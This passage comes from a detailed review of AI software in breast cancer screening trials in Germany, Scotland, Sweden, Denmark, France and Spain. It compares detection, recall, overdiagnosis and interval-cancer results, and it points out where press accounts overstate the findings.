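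PRAIM allows a rough test of the tags, because the software also scored the examinations in the control group.

| Examinations tagged normal | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| All | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 8,032 | 5,454 |
| Recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Biopsied | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Among women whose examinations were tagged normal, radiologists using the software recalled slightly more than the control group did, 12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8. If the tags discouraged false recalls, they should have recalled fewer. Radiologists using the software also found fewer cancers, 13 per 100,000 tagged examinations against 23 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20.

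This looks like the harm expected from automation bias, but the evidence is weak. The numbers are small, and nobody has adjusted them for differences between the teams. A radiologist who noticed a mass on a tagged scan may also have switched software before filing the report, moving that cancer into the control group. Even if the tags caused radiologists to overlook 16 cancers, the alerts would have more than offset that loss. But a screening programme could avoid the loss by keeping the alerts and hiding the tags, which PRAIM did not test.

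### More early cancers and possible overdiagnosis

Much of the extra cancer was DCIS, the non-invasive form. The table gives adjusted rates. Grade describes how abnormal a tumour's cells look, and grade 3 tumours tend to be the most aggressive.

| Cancers detected per 1,000 | With software | Without software | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
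| All invasive | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30.0% (+0.7% to +67.9%) |
| Invasive, grade 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | +9.8% (−6.0% to +28.2%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −28.7% (−48.4% to −1.4%) |

DCIS makes up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancer could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore possible, meaning that some women are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. They then go through surgery, and often radiotherapy, without any benefit. But some DCIS does become invasive, and finding it early may spare a woman a more dangerous cancer later. The detection rate includes both kinds of case and doesn't distinguish between them.

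The alerts explain only part of the increase in DCIS. Of the 204 cancers diagnosed after an accepted alert, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS. Those 61 are about 0.2 per 1,000 women, well below the adjusted rise of 0.6. The rest of the rise may have occurred because radiologists looked harder at untagged scans, or because the weighting left some difference between the groups. The mix of cancers found through alerts seems more useful than the mix in the overall figures.

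The fall in grade 3 cancers is strange, because reading a mammogram cannot change the grade of a tumour that is already there. If the two groups of women were alike, radiologists using software that only adds detections should find at least as many grade 3 cancers as unaided readers do. The result may be chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. It could also mean that the groups differed, or that radiologists using the software missed some aggressive cancers. A fall would be good news in a later screening round, where it could mean that earlier detection had caught tumours before they became aggressive.

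### Rejected alerts and the missing follow-up

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, which spared some healthy women a recall but may also have left some cancers undetected. If 5% of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer (an arbitrary figure), radiologists would have dismissed about 58 correct alerts. The consensus conferences may also have dismissed correct alerts among the 536 that radiologists accepted but that did not lead to a recall.

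PRAIM could not measure how many cancers screening had missed, because it followed women for as little as 200 days afterward. That was long enough to confirm the cancers screening had found, but too short for the missed ones to appear. Eisemann and colleagues planned a longer follow-up, which should answer this question and would also help show whether the software caused overdiagnosis. If the software led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would have become dangerous, women in the AI group should have fewer interval cancers and fewer invasive cancers at the next screen. If it mostly found harmless cancers, those rates should barely change.

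German women attend screening every two years, so the last women in PRAIM were due back in February 2025. The researchers do not appear to have published interval-cancer results since then. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, which tested other software at a single German screening unit, also had too little follow-up to count interval cancers.

Earlier work suggests that the alerts could prevent some interval cancers but not most of them. Vara's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* describes a study of 2,396 German interval cancers, of which 374 counted as missed on the screening mammogram and 468 had left minimal signs there. An alert points to something visible on the screening mammogram, so it would probably have helped few of the women with the remaining 65% of cancers.

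### What would happen if nobody read the tagged scans

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a programme in which radiologists never open a tagged examination. They kept the real results for all other examinations in the AI group and treated every tagged one as normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and radiologists had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Reading time would fall by less, roughly 43%, because tagged examinations took an average of 39 seconds to read and untagged ones took 67.

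Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's own account of the study, calls this "a practical path forward". But the simulated programme keeps its safety-net alerts, which the control group doesn't have, and much of the gain in detection comes from those alerts. Leaving scans unread slightly reduces that gain. It is fairer to compare the simulation with the same programme when radiologists do read the tagged scans, where detection was 17.6% higher than in the control group.

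In the AI group's raw counts, radiologists would have missed 20 cancers and avoided 1,885 false recalls if they had not read the tagged scans, or about 94 false recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Fan and colleagues used an American scale on which one detected cancer is worth 162 cleared women. By that scale, avoiding 94 false recalls doesn't make up for missing a cancer, unless the radiologists' time saved is worth enough to cover the difference. German women and doctors may value the two outcomes differently.

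Even the figure of 20 may be too low. If the tags made radiologists less careful, careful reading would have found more cancers in the tagged scans. The control group probably gives a better idea of the loss. In that group, 25 of the 1,202 detected cancers (2.1%) were in tagged examinations, compared with 1.2% in the AI group. Neither figure includes cancers that everyone missed.

Regulators have since approved Vara's software for more independent uses than PRAIM tested. Vara (2025) announced a European safety certificate, known as a CE mark, that lets the software act as an independent second reader. In September 2026 the company received another that lets the software issue normal reports on its own. MedTech Dive reports that at least one radiologist must still read every scan that the software does not classify as normal. PRAIM did not test whether AI can safely serve as an independent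 reader, although Vara says on its website that the study demonstrates this. Two radiologists read every woman's mammogram in the study, and only the simulation left out their readings.

Vara says the new product's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recalls, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures go outside set limits. This should catch a sudden fault, but it would be much slower to detect a gradual rise in cancers among unread scans, because women with these cancers would not be diagnosed until they developed symptoms or came back for another screen.

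Vara says that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous reporting "tomorrow", and AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that its use depends on national guidelines. In Germany, officials were still deciding how to assess AI within double reading. The impartial members of the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what public health insurance covers, wrote in G-BA (2025) that they expected the environment ministry, which oversees radiation protection, to take up the question.

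## GEMINI in Scotland: a check after two readers have finished

GEMINI evaluated AI in the breast screening service around Aberdeen in 2023. Readers finished their ordinary work before anyone saw the software's results, so GEMINI did not need the statistical correction used to estimate PRAIM's increase in cancers detected. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that ordinary reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women and the extra check with the software found another 11.

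### What the late check isolates

During GEMINI, two readers in Aberdeen examined each mammogram as usual, and a third settled disagreements. Mia, software from the London company Kheiron, scored the same images in the background. If the readers decided against recalling a woman but the software recommended it, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram. The panel saw the suspicious regions outlined in yellow and decided again whether to recall her.

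In GEMINI, both readers had already finished before the extra check, so without it all 11 women would have received a normal result. In PRAIM, the other reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway. Differences between groups of women can't explain the gain in GEMINI because there was only one group.

GEMINI's design does not fully separate the software's contribution from the panel's. The panel members were experienced readers taking a fresh look, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, and no comparison panel reviewed scans that the software had not flagged. But the panel looked at only about an eighth of the women whom the original readers had not recalled. Unless the original readers had missed far more than 11 visible cancers, a random eighth would have contained only one or two, so the result is probably due mostly to the software directing the panel to the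 right scans.

The readers also knew about the study. They found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in earlier records from the same centre, and recalled slightly fewer women. De Vries and colleagues suggest that knowing this may have improved the readers' performance, although pandemic delays or ordinary variation could also explain the difference. If the readers were unusually careful, the software had fewer missed cancers to find than it would in a normal year.

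### From 1,345 flags to 11 cancers

| Step | Women | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the evaluation | 10,889 | |
| Software recommends recall after readers decide against it | 1,345 | 12.4% |
| Panel recalls the woman | 55 | 4.1% |
| Tests confirm cancer | 11 | 20% |

One in 122 flags (0.8%) led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 11 alerts in PRAIM. Kheiron's software had a much lower threshold, recommending recall for 14.6% of all the women, whereas Vara's rated about 1.5% highly suspicious. In GEMINI, two readers and an arbitrator had also picked out most of the women with cancer before the AI check.

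The panel made these weak flags useful. Of the 55 women it recalled, 20% had cancer, close to the 21.9% among the centre's ordinary recalls.

Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive and four were DCIS. Seven measured less than 15 mm. Gerald Lip, who led the project, told Caffrey (2026) in *The future of AI in breast screening* that none was obvious on first reading. The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes most of them as "invasive and high grade", which is misleading. Six of the seven invasive cancers were grade 2, the middle grade, and only four of the 11 cancers, counting DCIS, were high grade.

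DCIS made up 36% of the added cancers (4 of 11) and 22% of those from ordinary reading, so the worry about overdiagnosis applies here too, although with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an earlier evaluation of the same kind of check, reported that 83.3% of the added cancers were invasive. The total of 11 added cancers is compatible with a true yield of about 5 to 20 in a group this size.

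Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration. One of the two original readers had wanted to recall them, but the third reader had decided against it. If the original reader had suspected the same part of the breast, these were errors of judgement, and the software's flag reopened the decision. Neither original reader had recommended recalling the other seven women.

### What the extra check cost

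The check raised recalls by 11.3%. Of the 55 extra women recalled, 44 did not have cancer, so there were four unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found.

De Vries and colleagues put the extra reading work at 6%, but they assume that one person reviews each flagged scan. The panel had two or three members, so the increase would be about 12% or 18%. The panel took no more than 30 seconds over 63% of the flagged scans and no more than a minute over another 27%, while an ordinary reading takes 59 seconds on average. Taking the midpoint of each time band gives roughly 12 hours of reviewing for each panel member, or a little over an hour per extra cancer. Overall reading time must have increased, because every review came on top of two completed readings, although the researchers conclude that it did not.

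The panel rejected 1,290 of the flags (95.9%). In 53.6% of these, earlier mammograms, which the software did not use, showed that the suspicious area had not noticeably changed. Another 30.2% marked features that the panel judged benign, 7.0% marked calcium in blood vessels, and 2.6% marked scars or other effects of surgery. Software that could compare a woman's current and previous images might therefore remove many of the flags, though it would also have to recognise the occasional slow-growing cancer.

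De Vries and colleagues calculate that a stricter threshold would have produced 896 flags and 45 recalls, and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The lower threshold used in the clinic produced 449 more flags and 10 more recalls, and found one more cancer.

Adding software to two human readers is an expensive way to find cancers, even if each review is short. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models 100,000 British women invited to screening at age 50. In this model, adding software to two readers gives the largest health gain but is not cost-effective, while replacing one reader with software is cost-effective.

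### Paying for the check with fewer second readings

GEMINI therefore looked for other reading work that the software could save. In an arrangement called "triage negatives", a person still reads every mammogram first. If that reader and the software both classify it as normal, the software counts as the second reader and no other person looks. If either finds it suspicious, a second person reads it as usual, so the software can never recall a woman itself.

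The primary workflow, which the team chose before collecting any data, combines triage negatives with the extra check. It uses a cautious threshold for clearing scans and a higher one for flagging them. Scans that score between the two go to a second human reader but are not flagged.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
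| Extra check, stricter threshold | Simulated | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage negatives | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Primary workflow | Live check, simulated triage | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

All changes are relative to ordinary double reading, and the last column is again calculated with one person per extra review. With two people per extra review, the primary workflow would reduce readings by 25%, and with three, by 19%.

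The primary workflow barely changes the number of recalls because it removes about as many as it adds. There were about 487 ordinary recalls, calculated from the published percentages. Triaging scans as negative would have removed about 59 of them, all for women whom only the second reader had wanted to recall and none of whom turned out to have cancer. The extra check would then have added 55 recalls, 11 for women with cancer and 44 for healthy women.

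The "triage negatives" version missed none of the 106 cancers found by ordinary reading, but with so few cancers, the true share missed could still be as high as about 3%. A version in which the software could also confirm the first reader's decision to recall saved up to 44% of readings and missed one cancer.

The team compared 17 arrangements, but only the extra check at the lower threshold was live. The University of Aberdeen says that AI could cut the wait for results from 14 days to 3. Lip explains in Microsoft's *AI detects 12% more breast cancers in UK first* that this figure came from modelling. The live check could not have shortened the wait because it began only after ordinary reading had ended.

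### What a replay of old decisions leaves out

The simulation uses readers' actual decisions and removes the second reader's wherever the rule would have let the software replace it. This assumes that the first reader would have decided the same way. But a reader who knows that only software will check most of their normal results might read more carefully, or might start to rely on it. Readers could also be less tired if they read fewer scans. The simulation can't measure these effects because the decisions were all made under the old system.

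Research on Google's mammography software shows that a calculation can miss a lot. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used old records from five English screening services to estimate that cancer detection would rise by at least 17.7% if the software replaced the second reader. For this estimate, nobody arbitrated the new disagreements between the software and the first reader.

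Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London centres. After arbitration, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be chance. The software had picked out many cancers that women were diagnosed with only later, and the arbitrators had mostly overruled it:

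| Share of later cancers recalled | Two readers | One reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software, 80 of them for cancers that were found between screens or at the next one. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because the software had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location was known. The arbitrators also correctly overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer. But about three-quarters of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with about half of the cases that went to arbitration with the software, so reassuring comparisons with old mammograms may sometimes have misled the arbitrators.

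GEMINI's version of triage avoids part of this problem, because a second person reads any mammogram the software rates as suspicious and the arbitrator never has to weigh a human opinion against the software's. The extra check still has the problem, because its panel rejected most flags for the same reason, a lack of change since the last mammogram. Some of the 1,290 women whose flags it rejected may have had cancer.

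De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count those cancers, so the number missed is still unknown, as in PRAIM. The last women in the study are due back around October 2026.

### Women the software never checked

Of the 17,153 participants with usable images, 4,992 (29.1%) never had them sent to the software because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Readers found cancer and recalled women at nearly the same rates in the affected and unaffected groups, so the error probably did not bias the results.

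The software also did not read 1,260 examinations, about 10% of those remaining, because they fell outside its intended use. The team sent it only examinations with exactly one of each of the four standard views. The reported gain of 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women applies only to those whose scans the software could read. The 11 cancers amount to 0.6 per 1,000 across all 17,153 women.

These failures did little harm in GEMINI because two people read every scan. In a service that used triage negatives, each unsent or unreadable scan would need a second human reader at short notice. If the timeout fault happened again, nearly a third of women would need that second reading, so the service could not simply cut the readers it no longer seemed to need.

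Other practical obstacles have little to do with accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found that eight of the nine English services they interviewed still relied on paper to move cases between readers, and the national computer system could not automatically record an AI result. The screening programme's rules also required two human readers. The University of Aberdeen notes that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening policy, does not recommend AI for the programme. A larger trial called EDITH is due to test AI at sites across the country.

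At least one of the GEMINI paper's nine authors, science lead Annie Ng, works for DeepHealth, Kheiron's new owner. Public research money paid for the evaluation. University and health service staff analysed the data in a secure workspace that the company could not enter, and the company checked the accuracy of the results in a separate workspace.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Kheiron recommended recalibrating its software (resetting the thresholds using recent local images) before GEMINI began. The team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds from older records at the same centre and allowed no changes to the mammography machines during the study. The software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in those records. The rise might be due to ordinary variation or to a software update to the machines before the study started.

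The shift was larger when Kelly and colleagues connected Google's software to 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. The software scored 9,266 women's mammograms without affecting their care. The team had set the software's thresholds on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found it was recommending recall two to three times as often as the first human reader, and they raised the thresholds.

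| Recall rate | Software, before reset | First reader, before reset | Software, after reset | First reader, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The reset achieved this at the first service but not at the second.

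The software still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as it had on the old images. But a given score no longer meant the same thing, so the old cut-off now flagged many more healthy women. Newer machines were probably one cause. In the older records, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women differed.

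Kelly and colleagues could spot the problem within two weeks because excess recalls show up immediately. If the scores had drifted down instead, the software would have flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, and the lower recall rate might have looked like an improvement. Only cancer diagnoses could have revealed the difference, and they accumulate slowly. The 12 sites found just 73 cancers during the whole study.

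## MASAI in Sweden: one reader or two

PRAIM and GEMINI reported before anyone could count the cancers that screening had missed. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women, has now reported that count. With the software, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group were diagnosed with breast cancers that screening had not found. These results are good evidence that less reading did no serious harm, but the difference between 82 and 93 is small enough to be due to chance.

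### How the score divides the work

The trial used Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored below 10 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, report what radiologists found at each level among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

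| Score | Readers | Marks available | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 (high risk), below 9.8 on the finer scale | Two | Yes | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10 (high risk), 9.8 or above | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 | 4 |

The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and again beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also circle suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and switched them on. The top 1% or so of examinations carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Where two radiologists read a scan, the second could see the first's decision, as is normal in that part of Sweden. They could refer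 difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

A radiologist therefore read every scan. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of women, two radiologists read the scan as usual. In AITIC, a Spanish trial, no human read the low-risk mammograms.

MASAI took the second reader away from 92% of women, but most of the cancers a second reader might catch are in the other 8%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of old records, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening.

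### The randomised comparison

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came to four screening sites in south-west Sweden, and only 172 opted out. Once a woman's images were in the hospital's archive, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading, so radiologists could not send particular scans to the software as they had in PRAIM. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew the assignment.

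The radiologists knew which group each scan was in because they could see the AI scores. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they couldn't choose the easier list. But they may have read differently in the AI group for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy, such as knowing that nobody else would check most of their decisions.

Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial. ScreenPoint provided technical support. One of the researchers, who heads Norway's screening programme, declared that her registry had a research agreement with the company.

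### Less reading and more cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the screening results for the whole trial:

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
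| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The software group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers. In GEMINI, 55 extra recalls led to the detection of 11 more cancers.

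The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, and nobody timed them. Lång and colleagues assume 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the 48,444 readings saved would take about 970 hours. The real saving was probably smaller, because the software removed second readings of low-scoring scans, and radiologists in PRAIM read scans tagged normal much faster than the rest.

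The gain in detection was smaller when the researchers first checked it, after 80,000 women. That check was mainly for safety, and they could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Radiologists had found 244 cancers with the software and 203 without, a gain of 20%. Subtracting those counts from the final ones leaves roughly 94 against 59 among the last 26,000 women, a gain of about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps to trust it more. The change could also be due to chance, in which case the early 20% may be as good a guide to future performance as the final 29%.

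Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, mostly DCIS. Low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three cases in each group. Radiologists using the software found 16 triple-negative cancers, a dangerous subtype, compared with 6 in the control group. These results are more reassuring than PRAIM's, where DCIS made up more than half of the adjusted increase. However, the largest rise among invasive cancers was in grade 1, the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100, and some of the women with these cancers may not have benefited from the diagnosis.

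### Cancers that appeared after a normal result

As in PRAIM, the extra detections may include harmless cancers. Lång and colleagues cite tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, which finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced the number diagnosed between screens. These interval cancers are a stronger test than the number of detections. They are usually found because a woman has symptoms, so they seldom include harmless tumours, and they do include cancers in women who were wrongly sent home because of a low score or a single reader's mistake.

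Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed before the next screen or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

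The main aim was to show noninferiority. The researchers were prepared to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. This is an impressive result for a method that gives most women one reader instead of two. But the margin is a judgement about what is tolerable. MASAI does not rule out an 18% increase, which would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a screening programme might find that unacceptable.

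MASAI had only a secondary aim of showing that the software reduced interval cancers, and the result did not establish a reduction. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes the researchers as saying the study "was not powered to show superiority". By the standard formula, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

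A reduction of that size is plausible, though it would require very good performance. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. That would be about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the control group, so 11 fewer would mean catching roughly half of the cancers that better reading could have caught.

Many accounts nevertheless reported the 12% as an established effect. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits *The Lancet*, states that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) says the company's software contributed to a 12% reduction, and RACGP, the Australian family doctors' college, told readers that women were 12% less likely to be diagnosed. Allegretto's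 headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, makes the opposite error, because screening by definition does not find interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the reduction "nonsignificant".

### Fewer large and aggressive interval cancers

The same accounts emphasized the types of interval cancer. Luminal A has a better outlook than the other invasive subtypes, which press reports generally called "aggressive". The counts below are from Gommers and colleagues, and the confidence intervals in the lower three rows were calculated from those counts using the usual log-normal method.

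| Interval cancers | With software | Double reading | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
| Larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| Invasive, not luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |

Every interval includes 1, so each difference could be due to chance. The researchers present these counts as descriptive. The rows also overlap, because a large triple-negative tumour is counted in each one. The three decreases are therefore much weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

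There is still some reason to take the pattern seriously. Radiologists using the software found more cancers of the aggressive subtypes at screening (98 against 77), as one would expect if they were catching them before symptoms appeared. The number of large tumours is also a useful check, because finding harmless cancers cannot reduce it. Including those found at screening and between screens, there were 82 large tumours with the software and 96 without. This difference also favours the software, but again the numbers are too small to settle the question.

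### Why sensitivity rose

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It is tempting to treat the sensitivity result as the proof that the interval cancers failed to provide, but it mostly restates the rise in detection:

- Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)
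- With software = 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Double reading = 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore remain with no reduction in interval cancers. The same caution applies to the larger gain Hall reports in women with extremely dense breasts, from 60.0% to 71.1%.

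The two groups should have started with almost the same number of tumours, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably ones that ordinary screening would have found a round or two later. Others may be overdiagnosis, and a few may reflect chance differences between the groups. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to tell these apart.

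MASAI did not measure breast cancer mortality, so even a clear fall in interval cancers would not directly show that fewer women die. Lång told Live Science, in *A second set of eyes*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for breast cancer mortality.

### Sorting, scores and marks

MASAI tested several changes together, so its results cannot show how much each one contributed. Radiologists in the AI group had a score, a sorted worklist, marks on some images and an instruction to recall the highest-risk women. Removing second readers cannot find a cancer, so the extra detections must have come from the other changes, or partly from chance.

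The software's marks on the scans may explain why MASAI found more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a Korean study called AI-STREAM, in which radiologists reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with software support. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study also in the review, software replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by only about 4%. The review calculates a pooled result for these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

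Sorting the scans by risk might also have helped. A radiologist reading the high-risk list would see a cancer about once every 14 scans, compared with about once every 200 in ordinary screening, and the American radiologists in the Evans experiment missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common. Lång and colleagues tried to use this effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was rare on a list, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew it was common. Radiologists in MASAI saw the score from the start, whereas Vara's alerts came late.

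Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag, despite the instruction, so they were not simply obeying high scores. False alarms barely increased. Lång and colleagues conclude that the software introduced no harmful automation bias, but false alarms can only reveal excessive trust in high scores. Excessive trust in low scores would cause missed cancers among the women with scores of 1 to 7, and there was no second radiologist to notice those.

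The team is now running the software on the control group's old scans, which the software did not analyse during the trial. Lång told Allegretto that this will let them compare radiologists with and without the score on examinations of similar risk. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

### How far the result travels

The women all came from one part of Sweden, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the scans. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and nobody with two years or less could read alone. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on the AI's score, or recall more women without a second reader. All the images came from one model of mammography machine, and the same thresholds may not work on another, given the drift that London sites saw with Google's software.

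Swedish radiologists also recall fewer women, about 2% in MASAI compared with 4% in PRAIM and around 9% in the American data from the 2000s. In Tidsskriftet (2025), the Norwegian medical journal, an outside expert called the trial solid but doubted whether the findings would apply in Norway, where the women, the screening interval and the recall rate all differ.

ScreenPoint has since updated the software. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which should make single reading of the remaining scans a little safer. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version, so the update does not seem to have improved recognition of the cancers radiologists miss.

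These questions are not settled, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

### Routine use in Denmark and a replay in France

Radiologists in Denmark's capital region have used AI in routine breast screening. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes this as part of the national programme and reports that reading workload fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled unnecessarily fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

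The fall in Danish recalls looks better than MASAI's result, but Danish radiologists had more false alarms to eliminate because their starting rate of unnecessary recalls was well above the 1.4% in MASAI's control group. The Danish women also weren't randomly assigned, so changes in the women, the equipment or the radiologists could account for part of the improvement. The Danish experience mainly suggests that large reductions in reading workload are possible outside a trial.

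The French evidence concerns only second readings. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* describes a 2026 study in which Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues ran MammoScreen software on old mammograms. The images came from about 42,400 women screened between 2015 and 2019, according to RT Medical. The software rated 76.6% of examinations low risk, and the researchers propose that these could go without a second radiologist's reading.

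The study also counted 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses. Radiology Business attributes these recalls to the software, but the software had rated one of the 12 cancer cases low risk, so the recalls more likely came from the second radiologists. If so, French second radiologists found 12 cancers and would have missed one if they had skipped the low-risk scans. Twelve cancers are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true share missed could be from under 1% to nearly 40%.

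Like GEMINI's simulation, the French study reuses past decisions by radiologists who knew that a colleague would check their work. Syfrah lists a French trial that would test the arrangement on new patients, with a second radiologist reading only the mammograms that score above a threshold.

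## AITIC in Spain: no human reading for low-risk mammograms

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI in automating the reading of mammograms. It used the same Transpara software, but under its AI strategy no radiologist looked at scans that scored 1 to 7, which came from nearly two-thirds of the women. The software declared those scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The strategy found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it missed 11 cancers in scans that the software had cleared. Those women were diagnosed only because other radiologists had read their scans in the ordinary way.

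### Two strategies on the same scans

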